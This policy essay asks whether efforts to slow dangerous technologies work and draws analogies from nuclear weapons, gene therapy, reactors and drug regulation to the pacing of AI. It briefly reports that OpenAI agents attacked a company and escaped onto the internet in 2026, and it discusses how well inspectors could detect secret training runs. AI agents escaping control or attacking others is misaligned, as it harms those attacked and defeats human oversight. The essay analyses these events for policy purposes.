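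Nuclear weapons have spread far less than people feared. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and countries such as Sweden, South Korea and Brazil abandoned their programs.

Kennedy was describing a possibility, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure what restraint achieved. American promises to defend allies probably kept several countries from building bombs, and the expense may have deterred others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also attracted countries that didn't want nuclear weapons anyway. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The treaty didn't stop North Korea, which joined, cheated, withdrew in 2003 and tested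 a bomb in 2006.

Part of the difference between the two treaties is physical. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large, specialized plants that international inspectors can visit, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory.

Editing human embryos is harder to police than either, because many fertility clinics and university laboratories have the necessary skills. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a third child was born later. Many scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on embryo editing in 96 countries. Seventy-five of these countries prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none of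 the 96 expressly permitted it.

The rules didn't stop He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies, but nobody else reported such a birth in the seven years after his announcement. An imperfect ban on a cheap technique can therefore coincide with a long delay, though the ban explains only part of the delay in this case. Editing is still risky, and parents who want to avoid a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested instead. The pressure to edit embryos may be growing, since American startups had raised money to research it by late 2025.

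Companies and governments want AI much more than parents want edited embryos, which makes AI harder to restrain. In other respects, AI falls between the two weapons. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips in data centers that use as much electricity as a city, so it somewhat resembles enriching uranium. But copying a finished model is even easier than growing bacteria, because the model is only a file.

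### What changed after the 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No major laboratory announced such a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company that July.

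No company released a model that clearly surpassed GPT-4 in those six months. Google announced the first serious contender in December. This was because large models take a long time to build, and laboratories kept training throughout. If the letter had asked only for a pause in releases, its supporters could have taken credit for a delay they did not cause.

Companies did change some of their practices. In July 2023 seven of them promised the White House that outside experts would test their models before release. Anthropic published a policy that September tying its safeguards to what its models could do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar ones. The British and American governments set up institutes to test frontier models.

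Governments acted too. The EU's final AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission's 2021 draft lacked. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California nearly enacted a strict law in 2024 and enacted a milder one in 2025.

Some of this didn't last. Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that Altman called regulation "essential" before Congress in 2023 but was lobbying 15 months later against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. It also says that most of the safety work was voluntary and led by the industry, and that the fight over California's SB 1047 encouraged politicians to treat regulation as a threat to innovation. In California, at least, that backlash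 lasted only a year. Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI.

Public opinion on AI shifted early. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at about that level for two years. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 80% considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half thought the same about competing with China.

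### Were the warnings responsible?

The companies' safety policies, the testing institutes and Biden's order all came before any AI system had done serious damage by escaping human control, so warnings probably did much to bring them about. But ChatGPT also contributed. It had just shown millions of people what AI could do, and politicians would have taken an interest in it even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

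The rise in public concern during 2023 is just as hard to attribute, because ChatGPT and the open letter came within four months of each other. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that headlines about catastrophe can increase worry, at least briefly. By September 2026 people had also heard about OpenAI's escaped agents, and many were worried about their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the highway all day and night.

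Incidents led to the most drastic steps, after three years of warnings had achieved nothing comparable. OpenAI halted training in 2026 because its agents had attacked one company and later escaped onto the internet. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models after someone flagged a vulnerability, as the security researcher Muhammad Amir recounts in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*.

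Even so, the earlier warnings may have affected how companies responded. OpenAI said in its 2023 safety policy that it would stop developing a model if the risk remained "critical" despite safeguards, and it listed hacking as one of the risks. When a model approached that level in 2026, the company had already decided in principle that stopping was an option. Similarly, governments had a framework for an ozone treaty before they learned of the hole in the ozone layer. We can't know whether OpenAI would have stopped without the policy, since an attack on another company is a good reason to stop anyway.

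For about three years, the pessimists were right that the letter would not achieve its main aim of slowing down frontier AI. Warnings led to new institutions, promises and some laws, but there is no sign that they delayed the models of 2024 or 2025. The pessimists' view has been less accurate since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic began to delay training runs and releases.

### The best case for futility in AI

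Amir considers a coordinated slowdown of only the most capable AI systems, rather than a shutdown of all AI. The slowdown would start when those systems reach an agreed level of risk, and the participants could verify it. He thinks even this will fail, because each government would have to slow down without knowing whether its rivals had done so.

One of his reasons is that knowledge spreads and nobody can take it back. When Anthropic suspended its models in June, it pointed out that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. Once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, recalling them is hopeless.

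But nobody can copy a model that was never trained, so limiting the next model may not be futile even if recalling a published one is. Better security also matters, because a company that protects its weights for an extra year delays copies by up to a year, even if the weights eventually leak.

Falling training costs are a harder problem, and they led Barnett to fear that a long pause would require a police state. If chips and algorithms improve at the rates used earlier to estimate the overhang, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $2.7 million in three years and $250,000 in five, and no government can watch everyone who can spend that much.

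A limit on the largest training runs could even shorten the time available to prepare. Suppose a leading company could build a dangerous model in 2027, and small groups could afford to build it in 2032. Society would have five years to study the model before it spread. If a limit stops the company until 2029 but costs fall as before, society has only three. The limit would work better if it also slowed research on algorithms, much of which happens at the leading companies. If the model is dangerous in anyone's hands, though, the two-year delay is still a gain.

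Amir's last reason is that inspectors can't examine a model as they would a reactor. They could count chips and measure a data center's electricity use, but it would be harder to tell whether the chips were training a forbidden model or serving customers. The Soviet biological program shows how long a government can hide work that looks legitimate from outside.

However, verification doesn't have to be very good to be useful. Suppose that inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting a secret training project in any three months, and that the project takes two years. Its chance of escaping detection in all eight periods is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so inspectors would catch it about 94% of the time. This assumes that the chance of detection in each period is independent of the others. If half of all secret projects use a site that inspectors will never find, the detection rate falls to about 47%. That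 risk of being caught might still deter a government from cheating, but it might not make rivals feel safe enough to stop their own development.

Amir thinks some restraint can work. He wants a rule that a human must authorize any use of lethal force, and hotlines between major powers for crises involving automated systems. He expects governments to keep such rules even if they don't trust each other, because weapons that start fighting on their own endanger the military that uses them.

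The same reasoning applies to some slowdowns. When OpenAI halted training in September 2026, it didn't need to verify what China or Anthropic was doing, because its agents had escaped and it had its own reasons to fix the problem. Companies and governments can be expected to slow down this far, at least when the danger to themselves is obvious. Any further slowdown that mainly protects other people will require verification or a good deal of trust.

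## Side effects of speeding AI up

People who want to slow AI down also rely on predictions about side effects. They say that haste will cause an accident and turn the public against AI, that faster American development makes China hurry, and that companies in a close race will skimp on safety. These are mostly perversity objections, because the side effects would undermine what supporters of acceleration usually want, which is a thriving industry or a secure lead over China.

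### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Suppose that rushing brings a technology forward by one year but makes a serious accident 10 percentage points more likely. If the accident would delay the field by five years, the added risk causes an average delay of half a year, which is half the time gained, so *f* is 0.5. If the accident would delay the field by ten years, *f* is 1 and rushing gains no time on average. In general, *f* = *p* × *d* ÷ *g*, where *p* is the added chance of an accident, *d* is the delay it would cause and *g* is the time gained.

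Gene therapy treats a disease by giving patients working copies of a gene. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare metabolic disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a virus carrying such a gene. *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger’s Death* (Biopolitical Times, 2019) notes that many accounts say his death set the field back a decade.

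There had been warning signs. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, two monkeys given the treatment had developed similar fatal liver damage. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* reports that the lead investigator owned stock in the company developing the treatment. The magazine Distillations reports that 691 volunteers in gene-therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and that researchers had reported only 39 of these cases as promptly as the rules required.

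In January 2000 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, suspended the Pennsylvania institute's human research. A second setback followed when children in a French trial developed a leukemia-like illness. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that the FDA halted trials of one type of gene therapy in January 2003 and eased the ban that April.

Researchers elsewhere kept starting trials. We can calculate the pace from the totals in *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989-2004* and later counts in Database Commons, *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2012* (2013) and *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023*.

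| Date | Trials so far | New trials a year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | 918 | |
| July 2007 | 1,309 | 112 |
| June 2012 | 1,843 | 109 |
| March 2023 | 3,900 | 191 |

The number of new trials had grown rapidly in the 1990s but was roughly flat from 2004 to 2012, though the field never came close to halting. Gelsinger's death is only one possible reason growth stopped. The treatments mostly didn't work yet, and the leukemia cases revealed a separate fault in a different kind of virus, so researchers needed better viruses whether or not regulators became stricter.

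### Nuclear orders before Three Mile Island

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* shows that American orders for nuclear reactors had collapsed years before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Many people still blame the accident for the decline of American nuclear power.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled |
|---|---|---|
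| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |

Utilities eventually canceled 124 orders, 53 of them before 1979. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986) say in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* that by 1977 there was already "a de facto national moratorium" on buying nuclear generating equipment.

The main reasons were economic. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, and by about 3% a year after that. Utilities like to have 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished, which made cost overruns more likely.

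The accident led regulators to stop issuing licenses until February 1980 and to adopt new safety rules that raised the cost of plants under construction. But utilities finished many of those plants, and the number of working reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet, and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from a goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, but Americans ordered only 259 reactors in total, so the accident can't explain most of the shortfall. It may have prevented a recovery in the 1980s, but high interest rates and spare capacity would have made one unlikely anyway.

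### A vaccine that survived its accident

The polio vaccine recovered much faster. On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked, and the government licensed it the same day. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus. They gave mild polio to 40,000 children according to *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden*, or 70,000 according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. About 200 were left disabled or paralyzed, and ten died.

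In May the government briefly stopped vaccination to inspect the manufacturers, and it tightened testing. Americans then went back to using the vaccine. The country had about 29,000 polio cases in 1955 and about 5,500 in 1957.

Parents were terrified of polio and had no other way to prevent it, whereas a utility that gave up on nuclear power could burn coal instead. Investigators could also trace the harm to particular batches. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of a history of the disaster, Treanor (2006) says it had several causes, including a method of killing the virus that manufacturers didn't fully understand. Treanor also notes that the case still affects product liability and the vaccine industry, so part of the backlash came later, through the courts.

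Many people already want AI, as they did the vaccine. But the public will be harder to reassure after an accident if nobody can find the cause or show that it won't happen again.

### Waymo and the escaped agents

California's response to Waymo in 2026 gives an early idea of how officials react to AI accidents. On 5 November, three of the company's driverless cars entered a closed construction zone on a California freeway, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred Waymo from freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

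The ban applied only to freeways, so Waymo's cars could still use city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) says the restriction will end when the company corrects the problems. Waymo went further than the state and stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year.

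Even a narrow ban can cause harm. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November. If the cars are also safer on freeways, some passengers who switch to ordinary taxis will be hurt. That is very uncertain, because cars with a good average on city streets could still handle freeway construction zones badly.

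The reaction to the AI agents that escaped from test environments has been broader but has led to few restrictions so far. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, perhaps that month. Some lawyers think the EU's research exemption covers the tests, so an investigation might not lead to a penalty. None of the three major proposals by members of Congress to regulate frontier AI has become law. Transformer reported in December that each would let the government block dangerous models.

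OpenAI lost weeks to its own pauses but still released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. That delay is small compared with the setback claimed for gene therapy. But it is too early to rule out serious damage to the industry from these incidents, because the lasting legal consequences in the polio case took years to appear.

It's also unclear how much haste had to do with them. To show that it mattered, a critic would need records showing that, to save time, managers put off a safeguard engineers had proposed. And predicting a backlash is an objection to acceleration only for people who want AI to advance, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might welcome one.

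### The security dilemma and the missile gap

A country that arms itself for protection can frighten its neighbors into arming too, which may leave them all less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Frontier AI has the second problem, because a model that finds faults in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's.

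American fears about Soviet missiles are a classic case. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviets would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles and America 70. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961 American intelligence, helped by satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, and the true figure was apparently four.

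The United States was ahead in intercontinental missiles and kept building them. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles as well as some older ones. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for being so far behind. His successors built enough intercontinental missiles to overtake the United States by about 1970.

So a mistaken belief about a rival probably made the arms race worse. But the Soviet Union kept adding missiles for years after America stopped in 1967. It may still have been reacting to the Americans, who soon began putting several warheads on each missile, or its generals may have wanted more missiles anyway. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found in 1974 that American forecasts had usually underestimated the Soviet buildup during the 1960s, so American planners weren't always reacting to an exaggerated threat.

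### Does American speed make China hurry?

Critics of acceleration need to show that China would move more slowly if America did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 article, argues that a race would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. It adds that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. These are plausible consequences of a race, but they don't show whether China's pace depends on America's.

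China's government had its own AI ambitions before the current race. In July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, it published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Foreign success probably influenced the plan, since DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go player in China that May. But the United States had no policy of accelerating AI for Beijing to respond to.

Chinese companies have reacted more visibly. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 and Alibaba presented its own in April, both within five months of ChatGPT's release. But they were responding to a product people wanted, and would presumably have done the same if a British company had released it.

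A Chinese AI policy that closely follows an American one may not be a response to it. In July 2025 the White House published an action plan called *Winning the Race*, and three days later China published a plan for global AI governance. China can't have written its plan in three days, and the plan called for international cooperation. In August 2025 China's cabinet set targets for spreading AI through the economy, something China would want to do even without a rival.

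China's clearest reaction to American policy has been its push to make more chips after the export controls. That was a response to a restriction, so it doesn't show that China speeds up when American research does. In autumn 2026, Chinese advisers refused to slow down when American company heads asked, but America hadn't slowed down, so the refusal doesn't show how China would respond if it did.

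A better test would look at Chinese spending on frontier training before and after major American steps, such as a large new data center or a long pause, and compare it with spending on other technologies that Beijing considers important. If only the AI spending changed, that would be good evidence of a reaction. Until someone does this, the claim that American acceleration drives China is about as well supported as the claim that an American slowdown would do the same.

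### A simple model of cutting corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. The version with two teams that know each other's abilities is simple enough to work through.

Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much the team hates losing.

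Suppose the leader is more capable by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth just under *s* − Δ to it at best. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The other team will therefore try to overtake unless *s* − Δ is at most *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being at most Δ ÷ *e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses Δ ÷ *e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

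| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if *e* is 0.5 | Chance of disaster if *e* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |

In the model, a race is more dangerous when the competitors are closer together or more hostile to each other. Supporters of acceleration can also use the result about closeness. If America speeds up and pulls further ahead, the model implies that it can take more safety precautions without losing its lead. This works only if the rival doesn't keep up, and it doesn't help with the race between American companies, which are close together.

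Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. In his main scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats the best human experts in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all followed a common rule on how much computing power to use for research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4%. Each company in the model gets all the commercial benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added danger.

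Those numbers are largely assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of competition so that companies choose that speed. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition in his model makes companies behave as assumed. The model is more useful for comparing policies. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk only to 54% if they keep racing, and one company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. Gan also concludes that the September accord between the White House and six AI companies won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

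People seem to copy a rival's recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game where an unsafe move took a player forward 1.5 steps and a safe one took them 1 step. Unsafe moves also paid more right away but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. The odds of a player choosing an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after their opponent had made one.

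The paper's title overstates its results. Players who had fallen behind took more risks, but the statistical evidence for this was borderline and depended on which other factors the analysis included. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and both of the main predictions they had registered failed. For example, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Each player also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company can endanger everyone else.

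### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before release, compared with six months for GPT-4. That month OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to train a model only if it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

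OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements are good evidence for the model, because both companies gave competition as a reason for a weaker commitment. The shorter testing time is weaker evidence, because OpenAI said it had automated much of its testing, and a week of automated tests might find more faults than a month of manual ones. One could check this by counting the serious faults users found in the first months after each release. If the shorter tests were as good, that number shouldn't have risen.

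Later in 2026, OpenAI paused training and Anthropic postponed it, even though the race was still close. The model doesn't predict either decision.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that drug companies also gain from being first but generally don't race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers penalize them for their failures. OpenAI faced possible lawsuits and investigations after its agents attacked another company, which made carelessness more expensive. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, poor safety hurts a company only if it wins the race and causes a disaster.

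Competition therefore probably pushes companies to cut corners, but the effect depends on who pays when something goes wrong. That is a reason to want liability and mandatory incident reports even if nobody can slow the race. Acceleration is also more dangerous when governments remove such rules at the same time.

### Medicines that came too late

Supporters of acceleration have their own powerful side-effect argument, that delay kills people who would otherwise have been saved. Economists have studied this argument most closely for medicines.

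Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. In 1962 Congress responded to the scandal by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe.

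Sam Peltzman, an economist who later studied car safety, judged in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards, and he found little sign that the drugs that reached the market were more effective. He estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on medicines would have.

Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins criticized Peltzman's method in 1975. He had inferred how well drugs worked partly from how much people bought, but patients and doctors can keep buying a useless drug for years because they can't easily tell that it doesn't work. The FDA also argued that the missing drugs were mostly minor ones.

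In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which didn't have the 1962 law, to estimate how much of the fall was due to the law. The number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law may therefore have doubled the cost of developing a drug, with the rest of the fall due to something that affected both countries, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries.

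Thalidomide is a poor argument for the 1962 law, because Kelsey had already stopped it under the previous law. But it does show that checking safety before a product goes on sale can prevent a disaster that later checks would catch too late.

The history of a single drug can provide evidence for both sides. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Other drugs of the same type saved lives without causing this damage, so American patients were better off without practolol but worse off for having to wait for the alternatives.

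The side effects also depend on how regulators speed up. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. A deadline may save time by cutting reviews short, while hiring more reviewers saves time without reducing the attention each drug gets.

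### When the comparison with medicines holds for AI

The comparison works well for a finished AI product with a measured benefit. If a program finds tumors that doctors miss, each month that a hospital waits for approval will result in some deaths. A faulty program can also do only limited harm, because the hospital can stop using it, just as doctors stopped prescribing practolol.

This argument works less well for the pace of frontier research. Under most pacing proposals, people keep the models they have, so they lose only what the next models would have added. Much of that would arrive slowly anyway. An AI might design a drug in a week, but testing it on patients would still take years. And if an AI system escapes human control, people may be unable to withdraw it.

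We can roughly compare the risks of delay and extinction by counting lives. About 62 million people die every year. If slowing AI development delayed by one year treatments that would prevent a tenth of these deaths, about 6 million more people would die. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.08 percentage points would save about the same number on average. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would lower that chance by a full percentage point should therefore accept the delay, but not someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

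Accelerationists are right that delay has victims and that regulators tend to neglect them. Kelsey became a national hero for the children she protected, but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a heart drug. To decide how fast to develop AI, though, we also need an estimate of the danger, which the two sides disagree about.

### Stock arguments against acceleration

Critics of acceleration also use arguments that can be made without evidence about the specific case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that competitive pressures "systematically undermine safety investments" when speed is decisive. Its example is the spread of addictive recommendation algorithms, which competition failed to prevent. This is a fair complaint about markets, but it doesn't show that any company spent less on safety because a rival was catching up. OpenAI's statement about relaxing its requirements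 would be a much better example.

Some people warn of imminent disaster without explaining how it would happen. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit cites the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The leaders know their models well, so their warnings are some evidence of danger, but the warnings include no account of how the next model would cause a disaster or how likely that is. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents is easier to judge because he described how it could happen and when.

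Writers also often cite gene therapy's lost decade as a lesson about haste, usually without counting trials or asking whether the treatments were ready. Someone who argues that haste could set AI back in the same way should say which activity would stop, who would stop it and for how long.

Critics of acceleration also tend to predict that it will soon produce AI nobody can control and that it will provoke a backlash that stops AI. Both are possible, but each makes the other less likely. If a minor accident in 2027 led governments to halt frontier training, the halt might prevent a much worse accident in 2029. A critic who gives both as reasons to slow down should say which they expect first.
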